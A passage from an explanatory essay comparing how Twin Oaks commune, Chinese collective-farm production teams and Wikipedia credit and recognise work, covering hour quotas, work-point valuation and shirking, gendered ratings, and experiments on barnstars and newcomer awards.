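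The list of creditable work is nevertheless long. Bernhards, who lived there for most of a month in 2012, recorded in *Integrating the Individual and Community* (2013) that members earned credit for looking after pets, laundering communal clothes and organising events. Members may also take credit for teaching anything to anyone who wants to learn it, so time spent teaching an apprentice roofer would appear in the accounts. Each year they fill in a survey, the Trade-Off Game, to say how they would divide the coming year's money and hours. The 2012 labour budget was 188,660 hours, according to the communes newsletter C.A.L.L. (2013). It included 15,000 hours for pensions, which reduce a member's weekly quota by one hour for each year of age from 50.

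The quota had fallen to 42 hours by then, and Twin Oaks now gives it as 38.5 on its website. Less than half of the work earns income.

### The childcare exception

By 2001, childcare was the one exception to equal hours. It earned partial credit, depending on the child's age, which the GEO article calls a practical matter rather than a philosophical one. A child needs care 24 hours a day, or 168 hours a week. At full credit, caring for one child would fill the weekly quotas of about 3.7 members (168 ÷ 45.5), or about 4.4 members at today's lower quota.

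The article's conclusion that the commune could support only one or two children at full credit is too pessimistic. Twin Oaks now has around 85 adults and 15 children. At the 2001 quota, 85 adults would owe about 3,900 hours a week. Two children would take 336 of those hours, less than a tenth. All 15 would take 2,520, about two-thirds, which would leave too little time for everything else. But this assumes that every child has an adult to themselves day and night. An adult who minds four children for an hour has worked one hour, and most people wouldn't count the hours when both parent and child are asleep.

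Partial credit kept the total credit for childcare down by making whoever did the caring work longer for the same credit. At half credit, for example, a member who spent 20 hours with a toddler would have needed another 10 hours of other work to match someone who spent 20 hours in the garden. The commune could have given the same total by fully crediting half the hours and treating the rest as family life. Edgar Cahn had wanted time banks to raise the value of this kind of work, whereas Twin Oaks discounted it because children needed so much of it.

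The rule seems to have changed since. Virginia Public Radio reported that childcare and farming now earn credit in the same way, and East Wind's *Our Labor System* treats childcare the same as milling lumber. Even with an equal rate, the commune still has to decide how many of a parent's hours count.

### The shortage of managers

Twin Oaks splits management into dozens of posts that are open to anyone, but it has trouble finding people who want them. Broadview quotes the rule that whoever runs "the million-dollar hammock business" earns the same credits as the person cleaning the bathrooms. Managers earn credits for the hours they spend managing, but not for lying awake over a late order.

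Around 2001, a few members suggested bringing back weights, with extra credit for people who took responsibility in their work areas. The response was mixed, and most members seemed to prefer equality. The proposal would have avoided the quarrel over whose job was nastiest, but members would have had to agree on how much responsibility each job carried, and managers would have gained free time as well as influence. In favour of incentives, Butcher quotes a communard interviewed in Hilke Kuhlmann's 2005 history of the Walden Two communities, who estimated that cooperation without personal incentives achieves about 80 per cent of what a community could achieve with them.

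Equal credit doesn't make everyone's standing equal. The former member quoted by Clutterbuck said that social capital was real at Twin Oaks, but also called life there a defining experience and warned that people who have left are less favourable witnesses. Being respected doesn't earn a member more credit per hour, but it may give them more influence when the commune decides what counts as work.

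### Hours reported on trust

Members fill in their own labour sheets. Some record their time to the tenth of an hour, and others round to the nearest hour, "perhaps, more often up than down", according to the GEO article. A member who did ten separate jobs in a week and added a quarter of an hour to each would gain two and a half hours, or about 5 per cent of the 2001 quota.

According to the article, it's hard to cheat much when your employer is the group of friends you ate dinner with last night. Padding hours gains a member little except time off, and those friends have to do the missing work. But members also ate together in 1971, when some were gaming the preference lists. Equal hours probably helped because credit no longer depended on how much members disliked a job. That was the easiest thing to lie about because others couldn't see it, whereas they can see roughly how long someone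 spent in the garden.

When credit is given by the hour, members can also earn more for a task by working slowly, without lying about their time. Robert Owen's valuers had tried to prevent this by crediting the time an average worker would need. In C.A.L.L.'s *Twin Oaks' Labor Credit System* (2007), a slow worker called Shal was grateful that the commune doesn't punish people for being slow. But Shal also thought that much of the commune's repetitive work could go faster without hardship, and elsewhere called the lack of any incentive for efficiency a major weakness. In 1979, East Wind began letting members earn credit in its hammock business by the amount they produced, but it dropped the option in 1981.

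The claim that cheating is rare rests mostly on members' own word, and C.A.L.L. reprinted remarks by another member who wrote that people could easily abuse a system built on trust. There is some enforcement. In 1974, a visitor named Gordon, who later joined, attended a meeting about a member who was 200 hours in the labour hole, about five weeks' work. Gordon wrote that such meetings had become very rare, partly because unmotivated people often leave first. East Wind displays everyone's hours publicly, and its managers can temporarily stop a member from claiming hours in their area, though they seldom do.

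Twin Oaks members can also use saved holiday credits to pay one another for personal favours, such as building a bookcase. The rule is one credit for each hour of work, but by 2006 it had begun to weaken. One member, Paxus, asked whether an artist could charge three credits for a picture that took an hour to draw, given the many hours of practice behind it. Paxus also asked whether members should be free to auction things for credits at any price.

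## Work points in Chinese collective farming

Unlike members of Twin Oaks, Chinese farmers under collective agriculture could not leave if they tired of the labour rules. For more than twenty years, most of them earned their living by collecting work points. A production team of some 20 to 50 neighbouring households credited points to its members for each day or task. Some villages were already using points in small cooperative groups in the early 1950s. After the famine of 1959–61, the team became the unit that kept the accounts, and it remained so until household farming replaced it in the early 1980s.

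### What a point was worth

A point had no fixed value. As Eyferth explains in *State Socialism and the Rural Household* (2022), the team's accountants waited until the end of the year, then subtracted production costs, taxes and compulsory savings from the team's gross income. They divided what remained by all the points the team had issued:

value of one point = distributable income ÷ total points issued

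Suppose a production team of five households has 1,000 yuan to distribute and each household has earned 2,000 points. Each of the 10,000 points is worth 0.10 yuan, so every household receives 200 yuan. If the recorder credits every household with a fifth more points, the total rises to 12,000 and each point is worth about 0.083 yuan, so every household still receives 200 yuan. If only one household gets the extra fifth, the total is 10,400 and each point is worth about 0.096 yuan. That household receives about 231 yuan and the other four about 192 each. All the other households share the loss, whereas an extra hour recorded in a time bank is deducted from one neighbour's account.

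The number of points a team gave for a day's work also didn't affect its members' incomes, as long as it used the same scale for everyone. Most teams credited a strong man with 10 points a day, but the Third Team of Nanwu, a village between Beijing and Tianjin, credited him with 6. Ten points in Nanwu were worth 1.08 yuan in 1969, so he earned about 0.65 yuan a day. Xiaoming Wei, a city student sent there during the Cultural Revolution, spent ten months as the team's recorder and later described the job in *Study of a production team in north China in 1969 and 1970* (Wei, 1992).

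The value of work points could differ enormously between teams. *Institutions and Work Incentives in Collective Farming in Maoist China* (2018), by the historian Huaiyin Li, draws on interviews with 131 former team members from 16 provinces. Some from Gansu, in the dry north-west, remembered ten points being worth as little as 0.03 yuan, while in Zhejiang, on the fertile coast, they could be worth 1 yuan. The commune, the authority above the team, also adjusted the sum each team could divide. According to Wei, it might let a poor team count 80 per cent of its cash and a richer one only 40 per cent, which kept point values in neighbouring teams close together.

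The formula rewarded attendance more than careful work. Suppose one of the five households puts in an extra day of hoeing, which earns 10 points but adds only 0.20 yuan to the harvest. Its income rises by about 0.84 yuan, and the other four households lose 0.64 yuan between them. If it instead hoes more carefully for the same points and adds a whole yuan to the harvest, it receives only 0.20 yuan of that, or about 0.03 in a team of thirty households. *The supply of labour by individuals to a Chinese collective farm* (Burkett and Putterman, 1993) found support in Dahe commune for the first part of this argument, that the formula rewarded attendance. The team paid members according to the average product of labour rather than what their own extra work added, so it could get too much labour.

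### Grain and debt

Teams paid mostly in food and distributed much of it by household size. Nanwu's Third Team divided 70 per cent of its grain equally among its 278 members, including babies, and 30 per cent according to points. Wei works through the distribution of 30,000 jin of wheat (a jin is half a kilogram). A family of four in which husband, wife and grandfather all worked had earned 1,690 points by the end of May and received 555.5 jin. Another family of four, in which only the husband worked, had earned about half as many points (840) but received 77 per cent as much wheat (428 jin).

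In December the accountants added up the price of everything a family had received, including the wheat, and subtracted it from the value of the family's points. The first family earned 4,050 points over the year, worth 437.40 yuan, and had taken goods worth 303.25 yuan, so it received the remaining 134.15 yuan in cash. A family whose points didn't cover its food went into debt to the team. This happened to two families in Nanwu in 1969, and the team kept feeding them.

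Huaiyin Li found that villagers lost interest in collective work when the equal share was large. Eyferth's interviewees, however, said that of course they had worked hard, because without points there was no grain. Both can be true, since rations were so small that even a little extra grain mattered. Eyferth puts the monthly supply at about 14 kilograms of grain per person, including grain earned with points. That is 30 per cent below international estimates of the minimum a person needs.

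### Paying by the task

Teams had several ways to decide how many points a member had earned. Under task rates, they credited a set number of points for a set amount of work, whoever did it. In one Henan village, members earned one point for every ten catties (jin) of grass in early spring, when grass was scarce, and one point for every sixteen in summer, when it grew everywhere. The team leader had to set a fair rate for each job and season, and somebody had to count or weigh the result.

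People worked fast under task rates. Villagers spreading manure raked the edges of as many rows as they could to claim them before anyone else did. An elderly man in Hebei estimated that four people on task rates could do the work of five people paid by the day.

When workers earned points by the task, the easiest way to cheat was to rush. A recorder could count weeded rows at a glance, but would have to walk along each one to see whether the roots were still in the ground. Several of Huaiyin Li's interviewees complained of careless work, and leaders sometimes made people redo a job. Teams therefore preferred task rates for work whose results were easy to measure, such as harvesting wheat or cutting sorghum.

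### Paying by the day

Under time rates, the leader could skip most of this counting. The team gave each worker a rating in points per day, and the recorder only had to note who had come. Many Henan teams split the day into three sessions worth 2, 4 and 4 points for a man. In Nanwu, the team committee reviewed the ratings twice a year. Young people started at 2.5 or 3 points a day and reached the full adult rating at 18 or 19, and people over about 65 got less.

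Once the rating was fixed, working harder earned no extra points until the next review. Villagers said, "once the sun sets, a full day of workpoints is earned". A villager could hit a lump of earth several times while the leader watched and only once after the leader left. People weeding a field could sweep the hoe over the grass without cutting it, which villagers called flying over the grass. A few slipped away on the road to the fields and rejoined the others on the way home.

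In Nanwu, people also chose when to work. A working day lasted about six hours in winter and twelve in summer, but a strong man earned 6 points for either, so an hour's work earned twice as much in winter. Some members worked more days in winter and fewer in summer, when the team needed them most. They took advantage of the rule without lying about anything, and the team responded by changing the rates. In early 1970 it divided the year into three periods, in which a strong man earned 6, 8 or 10 points a day. If the lowest rate applied to the six-hour days and the highest to the twelve-hour ones, a winter hour still earned a fifth more than a summer hour.

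### The Dazhai method

A third method, named after Dazhai, a village in Shanxi province that the government held up as a national model, spread in the late 1960s. Each member proposed their own rating at a meeting, and the others discussed whether it was deserved. Political attitude could count alongside strength, skill and effort. According to Huaiyin Li, teams that adopted the method set each person's daily rate this way every month or every few months.

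Members at a meeting could consider things that a recorder with a notebook would miss, such as who stopped to help a slower neighbour. But they had to remember and compare weeks of work by dozens of people, many of whom had been in other fields. Political attitude was even harder to judge, because neighbours could observe only what a person said and did in public. A member who spoke with enthusiasm at meetings might therefore earn as many points as one who hoed well. Twin Oaks had a similar problem when it based credit on how much members disliked a job.

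He Zhiwang, a former party secretary in a Shanxi village, told the interviewers that the evaluations there were quite fair, though a party secretary isn't the most reliable judge of whether a party policy was fair. Huaiyin Li reports that people who had shirked worked harder afterwards to win back their rating. But Li also counts 1966 to 1969, when teams were taking up the method, among the years when pay was most equal and the incentive to work was weakest. A likely reason is that villagers didn't want to tell a cousin, in front of everyone, that the cousin's work was worth 7 points instead of 9.

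Politics affected work in Nanwu even without such meetings. The team had its two former landlords collect human waste for fertiliser, and they earned points at the same rate as other men. But in summer the village authorities also summoned people with bad political labels two to four times a month for jobs such as mending a road, and sometimes paid them nothing.

### Seven points for women, nine for men

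A strong woman was typically rated 8 and a strong man 10. In Nanwu the ratings were 5 and 6, and women in one Henan village earned 8.5 points for the three daily sessions. Emily Honig, in *Re-Drawing Boundaries* (edited by Entwisle and Henderson), cites the memoir of Zhai Zhenhua, a student sent from the city to a village near Yan'an. Female students there could earn at most 7 points a day and male students 9, for the same work and hours. Zhai was disturbed by this but didn't complain, because the women couldn't carry as many stones as the men.

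In Nanwu, nearly all men between 19 and 65 had the same rating, and nearly all women shared a lower one. The usual justification was that men were stronger, but if teams had been rating strength, a weak man would have earned less than a strong woman. The committee used sex, which it could see without watching anyone work, as a substitute for measuring what each person could do. The same rating also applied to picking cotton and carrying stones, although strength matters much less for picking cotton.

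Women also had less access to some work. In Nanwu, men held almost all the long-term jobs, such as tending horses or making tofu, which went on in any weather and so earned points on days when field workers might earn none. Honig describes students in Inner Mongolia whose team leader wouldn't let women onto the threshing ground. When they pressed him for a reason, he could cite only tradition, and they eventually forced their way in. Honig relies on memoirs by educated young people from the cities, who were proud of such victories and often knew little about the village women's lives.

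Gail Hershatter's *The Gender of Memory* draws on the memories of 72 women from four villages in Shaanxi province. Hershatter's chapter in *Re-Drawing Boundaries*, based on interviews and local documents, follows Cao Zhuxiang, a widow who had learned to plough to feed her two children. In 1951 her village organised teams to exchange labour, but the teams had no way to reward harder work and soon broke up. When the village tried again, some households didn't trust women to hoe properly. Men turned up to hoe the same land, and the two sides argued over who should get the credit. By 1953 Cao was leading a group of 36 households that distributed work points. One of the younger women, Yu Yinhua, was learning to read and write, and mastered all the villagers' names to keep the record of points.

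That history makes it hard to judge the ratings simply. Women's work had fed many of these families before the revolution too, and now it was publicly recorded, though undervalued. Looking back more than forty years to their youth, Hershatter's interviewees remembered collective work as a chance to talk and laugh with other young women they would otherwise hardly have seen.

### Work without points

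*Work Points in the People's Republic of China, 1950s to the 1980s* (2025) describes a system that classified every activity in the rural economy. Yet much of women's work stayed outside it. Eyferth's *Women's Work and the Politics of Homespun in Socialist China, 1949–1980* shows that millions of women spent their evenings spinning or weaving, usually after a full day in the fields. Their families needed the cloth, but officials didn't regard making it as legitimate work. Eyferth argues that this unpaid labour, along with raising pigs and gathering firewood, helped to pay for China's industrialisation, because the state could put its money into factories while women kept rural families clothed and fed.

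The same was true of childcare. Fu Guifeng, an officially honoured model worker, was away at meetings in Beijing in 1958 when her small son fell ill again and died. Hershatter notes that official accounts of such women never mention that they might have needed help with their children.

In Nanwu, running the team didn't earn extra points either. The committee planned the crops, assigned jobs and put up with everyone's complaints. In early 1970 the Third Team had trouble filling its committee because several capable people refused to serve. Twin Oaks is short of managers too, even though it credits their hours.

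### What the neighbours could check

The record itself was hard to falsify. The recorder usually read out each person's points in front of those who had done the job, and members had booklets in which the recorder entered their daily points. Every month the accountant posted the totals on a board. Villagers also knew from long experience what a task should earn. A former recorder in Henan told Huaiyin Li's team that the procedures were very strict. They were looser in Nanwu, where nobody kept their own record and few people looked at Wei's book. Members trusted Wei partly because Wei was an outsider with no relatives in the village to favour. At least 80 per cent usually reported their work on the same day, and Wei had to rely on the honesty of the rest.

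Favouritism survived in forms that were harder to challenge. One leader put his elderly father in charge of guarding the melon field, where he could sit in the shade and eat melons. The father earned the correct points for the job, so only his selection was suspect. Most interviewees said such favours were occasional and discreet. But a former accountant in Anhui said the leader there gave easy work to his relatives and dirty jobs to people he disliked, and that nobody could refuse. The students and academics who conducted the interviews chose their own relatives, neighbours and acquaintances as subjects, so the sample can't show which experience was more common.

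Neighbours also limited laziness. Where members formed their own groups for a job, nobody wanted to work with a known shirker, who then had to work alone. Persuading someone to work harder was more delicate, and many preferred to complain behind the shirker's back.

The same scrutiny held back the best workers. Under time rates, someone who moved ahead of the row earned nothing extra and made the others look slow, and they would ask that person why they were being so silly. Lei Suqing, who worked as hard as she could to feed a family of seven, remembered being despised for it. Most people settled for a pace somewhere in the middle, so an observer would have seen little obvious shirking, though no one had much reason to do better.

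### Lin on the right to leave

The economist Justin Yifu Lin gave the best-known explanation of why collective farming failed. He described points as meant to reflect both the quality and the quantity of a member's effort. But farm work is hard to supervise. People are scattered across many fields, and when the crop is poor months later, nobody can be sure whether careless weeding or bad weather caused it.

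*Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959-1961* (Lin, 1990) uses game theory to argue that a collective in this position depends on its members to enforce their own promise to work, which they can do if they are free to leave. A hard worker who sees others shirking this year can withdraw next year and take away the benefits of cooperation, so the others have a reason to keep their promise. Lin dates the end of the right to leave to the autumn of 1958. After that, hard workers could no longer threaten to withdraw, and everyone had a reason to shirk. Lin considers this the main cause of a crisis that brought 30 million extra deaths.

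The argument requires that farmers really could leave before 1958, which is doubtful. Eyferth describes collectivisation as compulsory after 1956, with membership rising from 14 to 96 per cent within a year. Wei heard in Nanwu that the authorities had arrested several better-off farmers at about that time for joking that they were so poor they ought to form a paupers' committee. The farmers were soon released, but nobody in the village joked about collectivisation again, and announcing a withdrawal can't have been easy.

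Another problem is that losing the right to leave may explain a lasting lack of effort better than a sudden collapse. Farmers didn't regain that right in the early 1960s, yet Huaiyin Li finds that collectives in the more fertile regions recovered quickly. But teams of neighbours were again keeping the accounts, instead of huge communes. Shirking also wasn't the only problem in 1958. Wei describes crops rotting in the fields because officials had sent people to make steel.

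Li Zufan (2011), in *Efficiency of Agriculture Collectivization*, rejects Lin's explanation, blaming state control of prices and production plans and arguing that shirking was a rational response to it. If the state pays too little for grain, growing more isn't worthwhile, even with a perfect record of who grew it. Huaiyin Li studied the village of Qin in Jiangsu province using the collective's records, government archives and fieldwork. In the 1970s, a team there handed over about 11,800 yuan a year to the state in taxes and compulsory sales, an amount equal to more than half of what its members received from the collective.

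Louis Putterman's work on the records of teams in a Hebei commune in the 1970s is also evidence against the idea that points had stopped working. As Huaiyin Li summarises it, income was roughly proportional to points, and members responded when they expected more for their work, though a closer link between work and income would have made them work harder. Records made at the time are better evidence of who worked and what they earned than memories collected decades later, but they contain little information about how carefully people worked.

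Lin's supporters can point to the faster growth when families got their own plots. Output per unit of land grew by 8.46 per cent a year from 1981 to 1984, compared with 2.9 per cent from 1950 to 1980. But grain output then stayed below its 1984 level for four years. By Lin's estimate, the switch to household farming accounted for about 47 per cent of the growth between 1978 and 1984, and most of the rest came from more fertiliser and higher state prices. That is still a large effect, but the estimate doesn't show how much of it was due to the right to leave, because families gained control of their harvest at the same time as they stopped depending on points.

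### How far compulsion limits the comparison

Burkett and Putterman concluded that members in Dahe supplied some of their labour voluntarily, choosing how much to do, but that another significant part was probably coerced. Their choice was limited, because household registration tied people to their village and they couldn't choose another employer. In the later collective years, a rural man had about one chance in 5,000 of obtaining an urban registration in a given year, and a rural woman had one in 30,000.

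Even villagers with a skill to sell needed points. Nanwu's two carpenters could earn 2 yuan a day plus good meals by building houses elsewhere, which was three or four times an ordinary villager's income. To get grain for their families, they had to buy points from the team at 2 yuan for ten, though ten points were worth 1.08 yuan. For a time in 1970, the committee banned them from working elsewhere because it considered such work too capitalist.

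Members of a voluntary community can leave or stop contributing if they think their rating is unfair. A woman in Nanwu with a rating of 5 had to keep earning points at that rate, so the ratings' survival for years is poor evidence that people accepted them. Shirkers in a production team also faced pressure from neighbours they expected to live beside for the rest of their lives, which is hard to reproduce among people who can leave. Compulsion matters less to the evidence on measurement, because a volunteer paid by the row has the same reason to leave the roots in the ground as a Chinese farmer had, and someone still has to walk along the row to check.

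## Wikipedia: barnstars, edit counts and administrators

Wikipedia's editors are volunteers who can stop whenever they like, and most write under pseudonyms. Their standing on the site doesn't earn them grain or time off. The software keeps a public history of every change they save, so Wikipedia's records are far more detailed than those of a Chinese production team. But the community has never converted these records into a single unit of credit. It has several forms of recognition, with no official exchange rate between them.

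The barnstar is the most personal of these forms of recognition. It is an image with a short note of thanks that any editor can post on another's page. According to Wikipedia's own description, quoted in *Governance in Social Media* (2010), the custom dates from December 2003 and barnstars are "free to give". Editors have designed barnstars for different kinds of work, such as the Photographer's Barnstar and the Guidance Barnstar, which is for helping others find information. *A Wikipedia Literature Review* (2011) points out that the only limit on giving them is the giver's own reputation. Unlike an extra work point, an extra barnstar doesn't leave anyone else worse off, unless editors give out so many that people stop caring about them.

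An editor's edit count is the number of changes they have saved. Editors who reach a certain count and length of service can put a badge called a service award on their own page. Reviewers give quality labels such as "good" and "featured" to articles, not to people, though editors like to mention the featured articles they worked on. The community elects some editors as administrators, who can delete pages, protect them from changes and block other users. Editors can't make an article featured by collecting barnstars, and a very high edit count doesn't guarantee that an editor will win an election.

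### What editors thank one another for

In *Articulations of WikiWork*, Kriplean, Beschastnikh and McDonald (2008) used barnstars to find out which work the community valued. They extracted 14,573 barnstars received by 4,880 editors from a November 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. They developed a list of categories using two batches of 200 barnstars, then applied it to a random sample of 2,400. Two of the three researchers independently coded each part of the sample and discussed their differences until they agreed.

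An editor might use one note to thank someone for both fighting vandals and staying calm, so one barnstar could receive several codes. The shares below are therefore of the 3,060 codes, not of barnstars.

| Work recognised | Share of codes | Most common specific kind |
|---|---|---|
| Editing articles | 27.8% | Copy-editing |
| Social and community support | 24.9% | Commitment to an article or project |
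| Hard work of no stated kind | 14.6% | None |
| Border patrol | 11.2% | Undoing vandalism |
| Administration | 9.3% | Helping to vet future administrators |
| Collaboration and temperament | 8.0% | Staying civil |
| Templates, tools and policy | 4.2% | Designing templates |

(The number of barnstars behind the table is uncertain. The researchers discarded 274 of the 2,400 as errors, which leaves 2,126, but they also give the total as 2,272.)

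Editing accounts for little more than a quarter of the work people recognized with barnstars, even though Wikipedia's purpose is to write articles. Social support accounts for almost as much, and includes teaching, cheering people up and helping a colleague through a bad week. One grateful person can recognize this support with a barnstar, without anyone having to log the hours as a time bank would require.

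The shares don't show how much editors valued an hour of each kind of work, because nobody knows how many hours went into each. Copy-editing received twice as many codes as adding substantial text (112 against 56), but there may have been more copy-editing to notice. Some barnstars also returned a favour. More than half of the administration codes were for helping to vet candidates for administrator, and in one example an editor who had just won by 88 votes to 3 sent a barnstar to a supporter.

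Givers rarely rewarded settling disputes. Formal mediation received 35 codes and informal peacemaking 28, together about 2 per cent of the total. Welcoming newcomers received 15 and citing sources 18. Some of this work may have been rare, but givers can also reward only what they see and understand. Kriplean and colleagues note that edit histories are the easiest place to watch others at work, and that the public record leaves out edits to deleted pages, in-person meetings, and the reading and planning behind an edit. A giver must also understand why the work matters, often from having done similar work. One editor thanked another for improving a template, a reusable block of page code, and added, "I was thinking of doing that myself". Someone who had never built a template might not have noticed the improvement.

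Experienced editors gave and received most of the barnstars. Of the 1,443 recipients in the sample, 438 were administrators, as were 382 of the 1,537 givers. English Wikipedia had only about 1,400 administrators at the time, among millions of registered users. Administrators do a great deal of visible work, which could explain their share without favouritism, but a quiet newcomer was unlikely to get a barnstar.

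Editors also disagreed about what deserved thanks. One editor received a barnstar for removing thousands of articles that didn't belong in an encyclopaedia, and a mocking one from someone else for removing thousands of "perfectly decent articles that took a long time to make". A task weight would have required the community to decide whether deletion earned positive or negative credit, but barnstars let it leave both opinions on display.

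### Testing whether barnstars work

Wikipedia editors tend to make fewer edits after receiving a barnstar than before. Lim, Datta and Wise (2013), in *A Preliminary Study on the Effects of Barnstars on Wikipedia Editing*, collected 21,299 barnstars from the talk pages of English Wikipedia and compared recipients' editing before and after each award. They found this drop over every period they tried, from one day to 128 days. The thanks might have made people complacent, but colleagues are most likely to notice an editor during an unusually busy spell, and most busy spells end with or without a barnstar.

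Restivo and van de Rijt gave barnstars at random to separate these explanations (*Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, 2012). They started with the top 1 per cent, by total edits, of the 144,120 people who had edited English Wikipedia in the previous 30 days. They excluded administrators and anyone who already had a barnstar, drew 200 of the remaining editors, gave barnstars to 100 of them, and followed both groups for 90 days.

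Both groups edited less than before, as expected from Lim's explanation, but the editors given a barnstar slowed down less. The researchers report that the barnstar raised median productivity by 60 per cent. Five of the editors given one made no edits in the 90 days, compared with 14 of the others.

Restivo and van de Rijt divided each person's article edits after the award by their edits in the 30 days before it, to allow for some editors being much busier than others to begin with. The published medians are 2.94 for the awarded group and 2.21 for the control group, a difference of about a third rather than 60 per cent. The difference would be 60 per cent if both medians included the 30 days before the award, because subtracting 1 from each leaves 1.94 and 1.21. The paper's definition excludes those days, so either the definition or the percentage is probably wrong. The barnstars had a clear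 effect in either case.

The sample was also unusual because these editors were among the most active on the site and had never received a barnstar. Many of them may have felt that thanks were overdue. An editor who already had many barnstars might not care about one more.

*Good Question!* (2026) reviews an experiment by Jiang (2025) that found a similar effect on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Jiang gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen answers, and their writers went on to answer 15 per cent more questions. Even a sign of approval as weak as an anonymous upvote, which carries no note, seems to encourage people who are already active.

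### Awards that attract awards

The 2012 experiment also showed how stratification could begin by chance. The researchers gave the first barnstars to 100 editors at random, so the recipients were no better on average than the 100 editors in the control group. During the 90 days, 12 of the recipients got at least one more barnstar from someone unconnected with the experiment, compared with two editors in the control group.

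Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, meaning that early success makes later success more likely, even when the early success was luck. The first barnstar might instead have led to others by making people edit more, which would give others more to thank them for. Restivo and van de Rijt checked this by comparing the 12 with the rest of the awarded group, and found that the 12 hadn't edited significantly more before their next barnstar arrived. They concluded that the first award had raised these editors' prestige rather than their merit.

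That goes a little further than the evidence. A comparison involving 12 people can easily miss a real difference, and a count of edits can't show whether the 12 were doing better work. Another possible explanation is that a barnstar on someone's page reminds visitors that barnstars exist. But the gap between 12 and 2 is too wide to attribute to chance, and under any of these explanations an editor who didn't get the first award was less likely to get a second.

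The gap in recognition between two equally good editors depends on how one editor's advantage grows. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* describes later experiments by van de Rijt and colleagues, who gave people arbitrary successes in four settings. Each success multiplied the recipient's later rate of success by a factor that stayed roughly constant over time. In the barnstar experiment, the awarded group collected 14 further barnstars in 90 days and the control group collected three. If those rates lasted, the first group would collect about 57 a year and the second about 12. The ratio would stay the same, but the gap would widen by about 45 barnstars a year. After five years, an outsider comparing the two groups' pages would see what looked like a large difference in quality.

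This effect seems to have a limit. Stony Brook University's *study shows success breeds success*, a summary of the same experiments, reports that a larger initial success didn't produce greater success later. If that holds for barnstars, having one at all matters most, and an editor who wants to reduce the inequality should give them to people who have none.

Few editors seem to collect barnstars by swapping them. Widespread swapping would have produced a correlation between how many barnstars an editor gave and how many they received, and Lim and colleagues found none. However, they searched only current talk pages for about 160 standard designs, so they would have missed home-made awards and any that editors had moved elsewhere.

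### Less active editors and newcomers

In a follow-up, *No praise without effort* (2014), Restivo and van de Rijt added editors from the 91st to the 99th percentile of activity and found that barnstars raised productivity only in the top 1 per cent. In the lower groups, barnstars made no significant difference to how much people edited, and recipients were more likely to stop editing altogether. One might have expected barnstars to do more for these groups, since editors near the top of the rankings have little time left to give.

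The positive half of this result may not be new evidence. In both papers the top group had 200 members, of whom 19 made no edits after the awards, so it is probably the same group. The negative half is harder to explain. Editors who learned they were doing better than average may have decided they had done enough, as experimenters have observed in another online community. Or a barnstar from a stranger may have puzzled editors who didn't think they had done anything remarkable.

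Newcomers have done even less to earn an award, but Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, found that an award could keep them editing. Gallus worked with a group of respected editors on the German-language Wikipedia to set up the Edelweiss, an award given in the name of the site's Swiss portal. About 3,000 people a month made their first edit to an article, and a script selected the roughly 500 who had edited at least twice over at least five days and had not been blocked. A manual check removed vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts, leaving about 370 people, and Gallus chose 150 of them at random.

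From September 2012 to July 2013, the experiment covered 1,617 newcomers who received the award and 2,390 who did not. In the month after the award, 42 per cent of recipients were active, compared with 35 per cent of the others. Some of the extra activity consisted of thank-you messages, but when Gallus excluded edits to the award's page and the editors' own pages, a difference of five percentage points remained. Recipients were also more likely to edit articles (36 against 32 per cent) and to join discussions on talk pages (19 against 13 per cent).

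The difference shrank to about three points by the second quarter and stayed there for the rest of the year. In the fifth quarter it was small enough to be due to chance. The first award may not explain all of the difference in the later quarters, because a committee gave some recipients second and third awards and did not choose them at random.

The recipients didn't know about the draw. The award's page described it as an honour for new editors and their valuable contributions, but didn't mention how Gallus had picked the winners. One winner wrote to thank a mentor for help with a first article, believing it had won the award, and offered the mentor a petal of the edelweiss. At most, the article had helped its writer get into a pool of about 370, from which a computer drew 150 names.

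An award can therefore encourage people even if it measures only whether they met a minimum standard. So if a scheme keeps people working, that isn't evidence that it rewards the right people. The Edelweiss would also probably have meant less to newcomers who knew it was awarded by lottery.

The Edelweiss and the 2014 barnstars differed in several ways that could explain the opposite results. A named committee gave the Edelweiss and posted the winners on an official page, whereas an anonymous stranger gave the barnstars. Newcomers may also need encouragement more than established editors do, because other editors often greet them with a warning or undo their work. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) cites research which found that experienced editors drove newcomers away by undoing their edits, even when undoing them was justified.

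The same paper reviews other attempts to keep newcomers, and most did less well than the Edelweiss. A game-style tutorial didn't significantly increase contributions. In a trial with 244,060 newcomers on 27 Wikipedias, a special homepage with suggested tasks led slightly more people to make a first edit, but no more of them stayed. Nobody appears to have repeated Gallus's experiment elsewhere. Gallus warned against reading too much into a single surprising result, and thought such awards would lose their value if organisers gave out too many.

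### Inflating an edit count

Suppose one editor drafts an article at home and posts it in a single edit. Another editor then corrects thirty spelling mistakes in it, saving the page after each one. The first editor's edit count rises by 1 and the second's by 30. Like the villager who patches the same leak four times, the second editor really did all the work recorded.

This is also why Gallus refused to judge the Edelweiss by the number of edits. On its help pages, Wikipedia advises editors to preview their work and save several changes together, because many small edits make it hard for others to check what has changed. A newcomer who felt proud of an award might start following that advice, and their edit count would fall while their work improved. Judged by edit count, a successful award would then look like a failure. The same objection applies to the barnstar experiments, because Restivo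 and van de Rijt measured productivity in edits. Some of the 60 per cent increase could have come from people saving more often.

Wikipedia has long published a list of the editors with the most edits. Some people climbed it by making thousands of small typographical changes, at times with automated tools. Most of these changes were presumably improvements, so there was nothing to punish. The community coined a mocking word, "editcountitis", for taking edit counts seriously, and editors may use it against anyone who judges an editor by edit count alone.

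Researchers have tried to improve on edit counts. By 2008, a team led by Thomas Adler had written software that scored editors' reputations by how long their text survived in articles. Saving a page thirty times wouldn't raise this score. But the software gave no credit for comforting a colleague or chairing a discussion, and Kriplean and colleagues put social and emotional support at 25 to 30 per cent of the codes in their study. Adler's team didn't publish individual scores, and Kriplean's urged Wikipedia not to adopt such a narrow measure if it ever chose to display reputations. They proposed letting each editor decide which kinds of work to look for in others, so that someone seeking a vandal fighter and someone seeking an administrator could use different scores. They also suggested crediting a template's writer each time somebody else uses it.

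### Who becomes an administrator

Administrators have more power than other editors, and the community chooses them by discussion. A candidate answers questions about the chores they intend to do, their best contributions and the conflicts they have been in. For a week, any registered user can support or oppose them and give reasons. A senior editor called a bureaucrat then decides whether there is a consensus, which usually means at least 75 per cent support. The bureaucrat can discount votes from duplicate accounts or from friends recruited to vote.

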